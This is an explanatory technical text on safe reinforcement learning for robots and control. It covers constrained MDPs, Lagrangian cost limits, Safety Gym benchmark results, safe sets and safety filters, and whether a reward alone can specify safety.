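Success rates can hide how hard a robot works. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up after a fall. Their method is called HumanUP. The baseline used rewards that Tao and colleagues had designed for animated characters. These are the simulation results:

| Starting position | Method | Success | Action jitter | Energy measure | Torque safety | Joint safety |
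| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On its back | Baseline | 92.6% | 5.39 | 650 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| On its back | HumanUP | 95.3% | 0.56 | 92 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| On its front | Baseline | 99.0% | 11.73 | 1,015 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| On its front | HumanUP | 92.1% | 0.39 | 70 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Jitter measures how abruptly the commands change. When lying on its front, the baseline robot stood up more often than HumanUP's, but its jitter was 30 times as high and its energy measure was over 14 times as high. It also kept jumping after it had stood up.

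The torque safety score is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{average torque} + \text{share of readings above 80\%}\right)$$

with torque as a fraction of each motor's limit. A score of 0.72 means that the two terms in brackets add up to 0.56. Readings above 80% also raise the average, so the baseline's average torque must have been at least about a quarter of the limit. HumanUP's score of 0.93 means that its average was at most about 14%. The joint score applies the same formula to joint positions.

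Based on the simulation figures, He, Dong and colleagues judged the baseline too unsafe to run on the real robot, so nobody knows what it would have done to the hardware. Good figures did not guarantee success either. A version of HumanUP trained with a simplified model of the robot's shape scored 0.92 for torque safety but failed all five trials on flat ground.

HumanUP's first training stage applies few limits, and the policy it produced stood up violently, in less than a second. The researchers then slowed the motion to 8 seconds and trained a second policy to follow it, with penalties for abrupt and fast movement. When they applied all the penalties from the start, the robot never discovered how to get up, even though it was possible within those limits.

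On real ground, including grass and snow, the final policy stood up from its back in 78.3% of trials, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's hand-designed controller. It took about 6 seconds, compared with about 11 for the manufacturer's controller. The slower controller heated the arm motors much more because it pushed the body up with the arms, whose motors have less than a third of the leg motors' torque limit. So even a slow motion can use up one motor's margin.

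### Limits that end the episode

Engineers can also forbid a policy from crossing a limit. Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* for a robot the size of a child's bicycle that performs front flips. They posed the task as a constrained Markov decision process, which maximises return subject to limits, and ended the episode whenever the robot exceeded a limit on motor torque, total mechanical power, joint position, wheel speed or landing speed. Too much power would trip the robot's protective shutdown, and too hard a landing could break the robot.

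As in CartPole, ending the episode forfeits the reward for the remaining steps. These episodes continue after the landing, while the robot has to balance, so it still has reward to lose if it fails on landing. The limits started loose and were tightened as the policy improved, so that the robot could learn to flip first.

The flip requires motion close to a limit. The robot has to tuck in its heavy upper body as far as it can to spin fast enough, then open up again before landing. In three recorded flips, the real robot completed the rotation in about 0.8 seconds in the air without reaching any joint limit.

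A rule that ends the episode at a limit treats a joint one degree inside it the same as a joint at the centre of its range, so the rule alone does not create a margin. But Kim and colleagues also varied the robot's mass, friction, motor strength and response delay during training, and pushed it at random. A policy that stayed just inside a limit under average conditions would cross it in some of these episodes. The variation and pushes probably encouraged the policy to keep a margin, although they did not test this effect separately.

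Under the same limits, policies that copied a motion refined in an earlier round of training succeeded 93% of the time, while those that copied the original motion, which broke the joint limits, succeeded 49% of the time. This supports refining the motion first, but it doesn't measure how much the limits improved safety, because both groups of policies had them.

### When the limit is part of the task

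In a race, the aim is to use the machine's full capacity. *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2021) computes the fastest route for a drone through a series of points, without any learning. The fastest route nearly always runs the motors at their limits. This leaves no spare capacity to correct for a disturbance, so even a small one could make the rest of the route impossible to follow. The paper recommends planning with limits below the motors' real ones, which keeps some capacity in reserve but makes the drone slower. In a competition, the size of that reserve depends on how much risk is acceptable.

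Suppose the carriage races a rival that finishes in 1.1 s. The gentler plan takes 1.15 s and always loses. If the full-effort plan fails 20% of the time, it wins the other 80%, and a team that can tolerate a damaged carriage should choose it. If the same carriage delivers blood samples, arriving 0.15 s earlier has almost no benefit, and losing one delivery in five is unacceptable. The motion and failure rate are the same in both cases, so whether the plan is unsafe depends on the consequences of failure.

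The size of the reserve needed also depends on how much can go wrong and how quickly the controller can respond. *Time-Optimal Online Replanning for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) recalculates the drone's route at every step, so the drone can use its full motor power even when the model of its dynamics is slightly wrong, whereas a route fixed in advance needs a reserve. For the carriage, planning at 3 m/s² covers a loss of up to a quarter of its braking power and adds 15% to the journey time. If an engineer knows the brakes never lose more than 5% of their power, planning at 3.8 m/s² is enough and adds less than 3%.

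## Unsafe: safety as a quantity of its own

The safety margin a machine needs depends on what counts as a failure and how often its owner can accept one. The reward specifies neither, so designers often write the safety requirement separately. This requirement can take several forms, and a policy can satisfy one while badly failing another.

### Four forms of safety requirement

Each form of safety requirement starts from a set of forbidden states. In the simple game Frozen Lake, for example, an agent crosses a grid of ice and the forbidden states are holes. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) test agents on this game in *SAFEADAPT*. The strictest requirement is that the agent never enters a forbidden state in any episode. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this a hard constraint in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* and argue that safety-critical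 machines need it.

A looser form limits an average. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions to the usual decision problem, each with a limit. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it, the task is

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of the cost $C_i$ over an episode, and $d_i$ is the limit the designer chooses for it. The cost is often 1 on a step with a violation and 0 on any other step, so that without discounting the sum counts unsafe steps.

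A designer can also limit the probability that an episode contains any violation, or the probability of a violation at each step. Cao and colleagues limit the probability, in each state, that the next action breaks a safety condition. A per-step limit that looks strict can still allow violations in most episodes. If every step independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, a 1,000-step episode has a 63% chance of containing at least one. To keep the chance for the whole episode below 1%, the chance per step must be about 0.001% or less.

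The table compares three constructed policies for a delivery robot, with 1,000-step episodes and a cost of 1 per unsafe step.

| Policy | Average cost per episode | Episodes with a violation | Average cost in the worst 5% of episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brushes past obstacles for 25 steps in every episode | 25 | 100% | 25 |
| Spends 500 steps in a danger zone in 5% of episodes | 25 | 5% | 500 |
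| Hits a person, for one step, in 1% of episodes | 0.01 | 1% | 0.2 |

All three policies meet a limit of 25 on the average cost. If at most 10% of episodes could contain a violation, the robot that brushes past obstacles would fail and the one that sometimes spends half an episode in a danger zone would pass. If the limit were instead 100 on the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes, known as conditional value at risk, the first robot would pass and the second would fail.

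The robot that hits people has the best figures because this cost measures how long a violation lasts but not how much harm it does. If the designer assigned a cost of 10,000 to hitting a person, the robot's average cost would be 100, four times the limit.

The forms agree if the designer accepts no violations, since an average cost of zero means violations have probability zero. If each violation costs at least 1, an average well below 1 still limits how many episodes contain one. For example, an average of 0.01 means at most 1% of episodes do. A limit of 25 allows violations in every episode.

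### States that are within limits but already lost

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 25 m away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes at least v²/(2 × 6) metres, which is 33 m at 20 m/s. Even if the car brakes fully, it hits the wall 1.7 seconds later at 10 m/s. If contact with the wall is the only forbidden state, the car is not in a forbidden state until it hits.

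A useful safe set therefore has to exclude states from which the car can no longer stop. If d is the distance to the wall, the states that remain are those with

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{12}$$

At 25 m, this allows a speed of up to 17.3 m/s. A policy can always keep the car inside this set by braking fully at the edge of the set. The distance d then shrinks at v metres per second, and the stopping distance v²/12 shrinks at the same rate, since 2v × 6/12 = v. The car therefore stays at the edge of the set and stops as it reaches the wall.

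A set is *forward invariant* under a policy if every closed-loop state that starts inside the set stays inside. The policy can drive in any way inside the car's set, provided it brakes in time. A controller that acts only every 0.1 seconds has to allow for the distance the car covers between decisions, which is 2 m at 20 m/s.

The safe set also depends on the brakes. If they deliver only 5 m/s² on a wet road, a car that starts braking 33.3 m from the wall at 20 m/s hits it at about 8 m/s, even though it started inside the safe set calculated for dry roads.

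A rule that checks only the next step can miss lost states. Anisimov and colleagues label an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a forbidden state at the next step, and call a policy safe if its preferred action is never unsafe. They describe the label as conservative because it allows no chance of a violation, but it would not flag any action by the car 25 m from the wall, because neither braking nor accelerating would make the car hit the wall within 0.1 seconds. It would flag actions only in the last metre or two, when braking is too late. The label works for the car if the designer adds the lost states to the forbidden set. This may be unnecessary in a grid game without momentum, because an agent next to a hole can still move away.

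### Stable but unsafe, and safe but unstable

Suppose a controller pulls a carriage towards a stopping point like a damped spring, with half the damping needed to prevent overshoot. If the carriage starts at rest 10 m away, it passes the stopping point by 1.6 m, comes back and settles. The loop is asymptotically stable, but the carriage would hit a wall 1 m beyond the stopping point.

A robot mower that turns in a random direction at the edge of a fenced lawn is safe as long as it stays off the road. It is not stable, because it never settles anywhere and two mowers that start side by side soon separate. The chaotic walking robots in Young and Pugeault's experiments could also stay upright without their movements converging.

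A proof of stability can still help with safety. If a Lyapunov function L falls at every step, the states where L is below a chosen level form a forward-invariant set, which the loop cannot leave because L never rises. The set is safe if it contains no forbidden states. The carriage overshoots by about 16% of its starting distance, so it does not hit the wall if it starts at rest within 6 m of the stopping point.

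### How training enforces a cost limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a blog post introducing a set of test tasks, uses the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision to explain constrained training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance, and the car may drive recklessly if the money from trips outweighs the fines. In constrained training, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car stays within that rate.

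The adjustable fine is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Estimate the cost.** Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average the cost per episode, $\hat{J}_C$.
2. **Adjust the multiplier.** Replace λ with $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{J}_C - d))$, where d is the limit and η is a small step size.
3. **Update the policy.** Change the network's weights to increase the return minus λ times the cost.

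Suppose the limit is 25, the measured cost is 65 and η is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.4, and the penalty for each unsafe step increases. If the cost later falls to 15, λ drops by 0.1 per round, so the policy can take more risks for reward.

The multiplier λ stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero because the policy meets the limit without a penalty. When safety and reward conflict, a successfully trained policy therefore incurs as much cost as the limit allows, just as the fastest carriage used all its available acceleration. A designer who wants a safety margin has to set a stricter limit.

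The loop also raises the penalty only after the agent has broken the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that standard algorithms without a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. That matters little in a simulator, but Cao and colleagues argue that it may be unacceptable for a real machine that learns while operating.

Achiam and colleagues tried to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), estimates how an update will change the cost and chooses one that should stay within the limit. It also restricts how far one update can change the policy, with a maximum of δ. They prove that after each update

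$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

if CPO solves the update exactly. Here ε is the largest change, over all states, in expected future cost from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one.

This guarantee can be very weak. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is 1,400ε. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.07. CPO may do much better than its worst case, but evidence for that has to come from experiments.

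### What happened in Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Safety Gym to measure reward and safety separately. Its three simulated robots are Point, which turns and slides on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects are in the way, and their layout changes every episode.

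The reward depends only on progress with the task. A separate count goes up by 1 on each step where the robot does something unsafe. Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on 18 tasks with three seeds each. PPO and TRPO, a related algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, did not receive this count. The other three, CPO and versions of PPO and TRPO with an adjustable multiplier, had a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

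The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, with ordinary PPO set to 1. Excess cost is how far the average cost exceeds 25, and the cost rate is the share of all training steps that were unsafe.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
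| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The unconstrained agents earned the most reward and exceeded the limit by the most. The multiplier removed nearly all of the excess cost, but also two-thirds or more of the return. CPO kept more return but exceeded the limit on almost every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. They rank any agent that meets the limit above any that breaks it, so both multiplier methods rank above CPO despite earning less than half as much.

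These results don't show that safety requires giving up so much reward. TRPO with a multiplier kept 57% of PPO's return with the Point robot, 37% with Car and only 5% with Doggo. PPO with a multiplier earned no reward with Doggo, although unconstrained agents learned to walk well. A robot that never learns to walk also rarely enters a danger zone, so a low violation count can reflect a failure to learn the task.

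The unconstrained results depend on how the tasks were built. Ray and colleagues placed hazards in the robots' way so that reward and cost would conflict. The benchmark therefore shows that a high return can accompany frequent violations, but it can't show how common this is in other tasks.

Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost separate from reward because, even if some fixed penalty would produce the desired level of safety, a designer cannot check in advance which one. A separate cost may also transfer between tasks, because a robot should avoid striking people whatever it is building. But a cost function can also be incomplete. The easier goal tasks contain a vase that the cost function does not cover, so a robot could knock it over in every episode and still have a cost of zero.

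### Later tests and the length of violations

Safety Gym depended on software that its developers stopped updating after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds it and adds more robots, tasks that use camera images, and tasks for several agents. In its velocity tasks, a robot earns more reward by moving faster but incurs a cost above a speed limit. It also adjusts the Point and Car robots to reduce excessive oscillation, so scores from the two versions may not be directly comparable.

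Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, trained five constrained algorithms on three of the new tasks. In one, Point earns reward for circling without crossing a boundary. In another, it must reach goals while avoiding danger zones. In the third, a hopping robot must obey a speed limit. The cost limit was 25 throughout, and the figures are averages over three seeds.

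| Algorithm | Circle: return | Circle: cost | Goal: return | Goal: cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO with multiplier | 19.8 | 74.7 | −1.6 | 27.1 | 868 | 15.1 |
| CPO | 35.5 | 13.2 | −0.4 | 42.6 | 531 | 18.7 |
| SAC with multiplier | 57.5 | 182.4 | 25.7 | 57.1 | 1,218 | 264.9 |
| SAC with barrier | 44.5 | 119.5 | 26.4 | 64.6 | 1,175 | 369.3 |
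| Worst-case SAC | 1.3 | 92.7 | −5.1 | 42.0 | 458 | 74.6 |

The barrier version replaces the multiplier with a penalty based on a smoothed logarithm. Worst-case SAC limits the average cost over the worst half of outcomes rather than over all outcomes.

Only three of the 15 averages are within the limit, and on every task the algorithm with the highest return had a cost at least twice the limit. CPO met the limit on two tasks and TRPO with a multiplier on one, which reverses their order in Ray and colleagues' results. The choice of tasks, smaller networks and different training settings may all have contributed to the difference. Each trained policy was tested for only ten episodes, so a cost of 27.1 is not clearly different from the limit of 25.

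Eckel and colleagues were mainly interested in how violations are distributed over time. A robot that touches a danger zone on 25 separate occasions for one step each has the same cost as one that stays inside for 25 steps in a row. Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), separates them:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
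2. Take the largest of these values in each batch of training episodes.
3. Average over batches. In their experiments, they kept only the highest 10% of the batch values and did this separately for each third of training.

In a 1,000-step episode, the brief touches get a score of 0.001 and the long stay gets 0.025. Dividing by episode length also keeps a hopping robot from looking safe just because it falls over early and has little time to incur costs.

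The clearest example comes from Circle2D, a small task in which an agent approaches a target surrounded by an unsafe region. On its hardest level, CPO and worst-case SAC were both unsafe in 11% of training steps, but worst-case SAC's longest violations lasted much longer in the last third of training, with an EMCC of 0.50 compared with 0.20 for CPO.

Other comparisons are less reliable because TRPO and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the SAC variants collected one. The largest value among 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value from a single episode, even if the policies behave identically. This makes the SAC variants look safer than they are, but it can't explain CPO's lower score on Circle2D.

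A low EMCC doesn't mean that a policy is safe. On an easier level of Circle2D, TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest score in the last two-thirds of training because it learned to take the shortest route through the costly region. Its final cost was 9.4, against a limit of 5. The metric also doesn't measure severity, so a high-speed collision that lasts one step scores the same as a light touch.

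### Restricting the policy to safe controllers

A designer can block unsafe actions instead of penalizing them. Cao and colleagues describe safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace it with a safe one if the safety margin is too small. For the car, a filter would override the policy and brake fully when the distance to the wall is about to fall below the stopping distance.

Abruptly replacing the policy's action can make learning harder, because once the filter takes over, many different proposed actions lead to the same result and the agent learns little about which was better. Cao and colleagues instead blend the policy's action with a safe action, giving the safe one more weight as danger increases. With equal weights, the variance of the policy's random exploration falls to a quarter. Their method requires someone to design a safe action for every state in advance.

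Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, restricted a policy to choosing among controllers designed to be safe. The task was to fly a simulated quadcopter to a point and hover there. At each decision, the policy chose a set of feedback gains from a fixed table rather than commanding the motors directly. The gains determined how strongly the controller responded to errors in position, velocity and other quantities. Every set of gains was stable on its own.

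The reward penalised tracking errors, tilting, rotation, control effort and changes in gains. Tsai and colleagues compared the trained policy with versions that sometimes chose actions at random and one that always did. Each policy flew 40 simulated flights of 10 seconds.

| Choice of gains | Average reward | Average changes of gains | Unsafe terminations | Largest pitch angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
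| Trained policy | −1,873 | 27 | 0 | 18.0° |
| Random 10% of the time | −1,914 | 206 | 0 | 18.0° |
| Random 30% of the time | −2,143 | 515 | 0 | 18.3° |
| Always random | −2,353 | 987 | 0 | 18.8° |

These flight tests showed the reverse of Safety Gym. Rewards differed considerably, but no flight ended unsafely or broke the limits on attitude, position or velocity. Since even random choices were safe in these tests, the safety came from the table of controllers and not from what the policy had learned. Forty flights without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

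The reward gap between the trained and random policies may be weak evidence of a difference in flying quality. The random policy changed the gains about 960 more times per flight, and each change carried a penalty. Tsai and colleagues do not give the size of that penalty, but 0.5 per change would account for the whole gap. They also did not test a policy that commands the motors directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unrestricted policy would have been less safe.

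Their mathematical guarantee assumes an accurate model of the quadcopter. The controller uses the model to cancel the quadcopter's nonlinear dynamics, leaving a linear equation for the tracking error. That equation has no term for wind or model errors, and the proof does not account for limits on motor power. The simulations used only one mass and one set of inertia values.

The proof also treats each set of gains as fixed, while the policy switches between them. It gives each set its own Lyapunov function, and therefore its own invariant set. Switching between stable controllers can make a loop unstable, as two constructed examples show:

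$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

If the error is multiplied by the same one of the two matrices at every step, it eventually shrinks to zero. If the two matrices alternate, the error can grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. To rule this out, the proof would need one safe set that every controller in the table preserves.

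Even without switching, the error under a stable controller can exceed a limit on its size before it shrinks. Multiplying the error (0, 1) by $A_1$ gives (2, 0.5), which is about twice as large, although later steps bring it back toward zero. Tsai and colleagues define one version of their safe set by limiting the error's size, and they infer from stability that the drone will stay inside it. That inference needs an extra condition, such as requiring that the error never grow from one step to the next.

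## Does reward alone underdetermine safety?

Cost limits and tables of safe controllers both add information that the reward left out. Designers would need neither if a high return were enough to show that a policy is safe. The argument that it isn't enough has three premises:

1. The return reduces a policy to one number, so many policies share the same return.
2. Among policies with equal or nearly equal returns, some are safe and some are unsafe.
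3. Training on the return gives an algorithm no reason to prefer the safe ones.

If all three premises hold, the reward underdetermines safety because it doesn't distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones. Each premise holds for many tasks but not all.

### Policies that share a return

Some policies earn the same return under every reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no change to the reward can rank one above the other. Similarly, two driving policies could differ only in what they do after a skid, with one braking and the other accelerating. If no car ever skids in training, both earn the same return and are equally safe in training, but they would act differently if a car later skidded on an icy road.

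Other ties depend on how high the return is. Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route worth 0 points, a middle route worth 50 or a fast route worth 100. It can average 50 by always taking the middle route, by tossing a coin between the other two, or by mixing these plans in any proportion. It can average 100 only by always taking the fast route. A reward can therefore have a single best policy, and it would fully determine the result if the algorithm found that policy exactly. But real training usually stops a little short of the best return, where there are usually infinitely many possible policies.

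### Equal returns with different risks

Suppose the fast route causes 0.2 near misses per trip and the other routes cause none. The robot that always takes the middle route and the robot that tosses a coin both average 50 points, but the coin-tossing robot causes 0.1 near misses per trip.

Policies with the same expected return but different expected costs are hard to avoid. A policy that picks one of two others at random before each episode has the average of their returns and the average of their costs. It follows that some policies will tie on return and differ in cost unless expected cost is a straight-line function of expected return. If that line slopes down, a higher return always means fewer violations, so return alone shows which policy is safer. If it slopes up, every gain in return brings more violations.

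This reasoning doesn't show at what level of return the ties occur. They could all be among mediocre policies, while every policy near the best return is safe. The premise therefore needs evidence from high-scoring policies. One example is the CartPole policy that drifted but still scored a perfect 500. Another is the control problem in which a stabilising controller did less than 0.1% worse on the objective than the diverging optimum.

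A high enough average return can rule out frequent safety violations if each violation loses enough reward. But even if a crash forfeits all of an episode's reward, a tester needs an average return within 0.001% of the maximum to rule out more than one crash in 100,000 episodes. In a highly random task, even a policy that never crashes may not come that close.

### Biases in the algorithm

Abel and colleagues study which policies a reward favours and leave the learning process for later work. The distinction matters because the third premise is true of the return but often false of training as a whole. Every algorithm is more likely to produce some of the tied policies than others.

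Random exploration during training can lead an algorithm to prefer safer policies. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes of equal length, one that follows the edge of a drop for ten steps and one that stays well away from it. Training replaces one action in ten with a move in one of four directions, chosen at random. On the edge, the robot then has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step, or about 22% over the route. An algorithm that includes these random moves when it scores a policy will prefer the route away from the edge, even though both routes earn the same reward without them. An algorithm that scores the policy as if there were no random moves has no such preference. Evolution strategies have a similar bias towards policies that still perform well when their weights are changed.

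Other training practices can make a policy less safe. In He, Zhou and colleagues' muscle simulations, an entropy bonus computed before actions were squashed into their allowed range pushed most actions close to their limits without increasing return. A penalty for moving away from the original policy can help or harm safety, since it preserves the original's behavior, whether safe or unsafe.

The third premise should therefore say that the return does not favour the safe policy, though the algorithm's bias may. Anyone who relies on that bias has to show that it favours safety in the task at hand.

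### The reward hypothesis

The natural reply is that these are all bad rewards. If the cart should stay near the middle, the reward should be higher there, and if near misses matter, each one should lower the reward. This reply draws on the reward hypothesis, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's 2004 proposal that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Safety is a purpose, so if the hypothesis is true, some reward must express it.

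Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. Under their definitions, a reward can reproduce the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- **Completeness.** The ranking compares any two gambles, though it may call them equal.
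- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

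The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and they are enough to assign a number to every history. A designer could use the change in that number at each step as the agent's reward, but computing it might require remembering everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom guarantees a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

A limit on average cost breaks two of these axioms, and one of the smallest possible decision problems is enough to show it.

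### A policy that takes the risk 30% of the time

At every step, an agent chooses between a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0. Its average cost may not exceed 0.3. Taking the risky action more often raises reward and cost equally, so the best policy within the limit takes it 30% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.3 per step.

Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost. The risky action is then worth 1 − λ, and the safe action is still worth 0.

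| Penalty λ | Value of the risky action | Best policy | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | always take the risk | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | every policy ties | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −1 | never take the risk | 0 |

No penalty makes the 30% policy the only optimal one. If the penalty is below 1, the agent takes the risk at every step and breaks the limit. If it is above 1, the agent gives up all the reward that the limit allows. At exactly 1, the 30% policy is optimal, but so is the policy that always takes the risk.

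Independence fails because the limit makes "always safe" better than "always risky", but mixing each policy 30/70 with the safe action reverses the ranking. The first mixture still earns 0, while the second takes the risk 30% of the time, meets the limit and earns 0.3. Continuity fails too. The 30% policy is better than always playing safe, which is better than always taking the risk. But any mixture of the 30% policy and always taking the risk breaks the limit, so none is exactly as good as playing safe. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both failures with a similar two-action example.

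A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the limit itself is irrational. If each violation does the same harm, the reward can include a fixed penalty for it, and an agent that knows the penalty should take the risk always or never. There is little reason to accept 30% and reject 31%. This answer is good when the designer knows the harm, but weaker when someone else has fixed the total, as when a regulator lets a factory exceed a noise level on 30% of nights. Csaba Szepesvári, who raised this challenge in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), makes the practical point that the problems people want to solve are often easiest to specify with several objectives.

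### Why a correct price may not give a correct policy

The same difficulty appears in larger tasks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, from a base, $R_0$. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If it chooses between its two options with equal probability every time, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

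One possible reward gives the agent 1 per step at the base, $\lambda_1$ per step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ per step in $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent moves into the region with that weight and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every policy gets the same reward.

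The general reason is that an ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while a problem with a cost limit often requires randomising. When it does, the correct weights have to give the same score to the policy the designer wants and to others that may break the limit. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result, that stationary rewards (ones that stay the same over time) cannot in general express a broad class of problems that includes constrained MDPs.

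An earlier theorem by the same four researchers seems to contradict this, but the 30% example shows how both results can be right. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a constrained problem and its penalised version have the same optimal value, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limits with room to spare.

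If the agent takes the risk with probability p, its penalised score is

$$p - \lambda\,(p - 0.3)$$

For any λ ≥ 0, the highest achievable score is an upper bound on the best return within the limit. This bound is 0.65 at λ = 0.5 and 0.6 at λ = 2. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes it. The minimum is 0.3, at λ = 1, which equals the best return within the limit, so the duality gap is zero. But at λ = 1 the score is 0.3 for every p, so solving the dual problem gives the correct λ and the best return without identifying the policy.

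The proof uses the fact that mixing policies mixes their returns and costs, so the best return can't curve upwards as the cost limit loosens. It can rise in a straight line, as it does here from (cost 0, return 0) to (cost 1, return 1). A fixed penalty can't single out a point in the middle of a straight line, but it can single out a corner. For example, if a third action earns 0.6 and costs 0.3, any penalty between about 0.57 and 2 makes that action the only best choice. Whether a fixed penalty is enough therefore depends on the task.

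Entropy bonuses change the answer again. If training adds 0.1 times the policy's entropy to the score, a penalty of about 1.085 makes 30% the single best probability in the two-action example. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because entropy depends on the whole policy rather than on one action. The best probability is also sensitive to the penalty, falling from 50% at a penalty of 1 to 12% at 1.2.

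### Giving the agent a memory

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by training a policy whose state includes the current penalty multiplier, then continuing to update the multiplier while the policy runs. In the 30% example, the multiplier rises by 0.7η after a risky step and falls by 0.3η after a safe one, where η is the step size. The agent takes the risk when the multiplier is below 1 and abstains when it is above 1. In the long run, the increases and decreases balance at three risky steps in every ten.

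The policy at any one moment is still wrong, since it either always takes the risk or never does, and an engineer who stopped the updates would be left with one of these extremes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the updates continue, the system meets its limits in the long run with probability one, and that its return is close to the best possible if η is small. In a test with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

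An agent can meet a limit on its long-run average violation rate even if it commits many violations early on. With η = 0.1 and a multiplier that starts at 0, the agent in the 30% example takes the risk 15 times in a row before the multiplier passes 1. After that, its total stays about 10 violations above its allowance, although the average still tends to 0.3. Starting the multiplier at 1 removes most of the excess.

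A simpler form of memory tracks the total cost so far. Suppose the agent may take the risk at most three times in ten steps. If the state includes the number of risks already taken, the reward can be 1 for each of the first three, with a large penalty for a fourth. The best policy then takes exactly three, without randomising. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) develops this idea for limits on the average cost, the probability of exceeding a budget, and the average cost in the worst cases. The penalty doesn't have to be enormous. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier work in which the penalty becomes infinite once the agent has used up its budget, and replaces it with a bounded one based on how each step changes the constraint record.

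Adding the right memory to the state lets an ordinary reward express a limit that it couldn't express before. Theorems about what a reward can't do therefore depend on how the state is described.

### Requirements that a reward cannot rank

Abel and colleagues ask which tasks a Markov reward can express when the state description is fixed. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they prove that some tasks have no matching reward.

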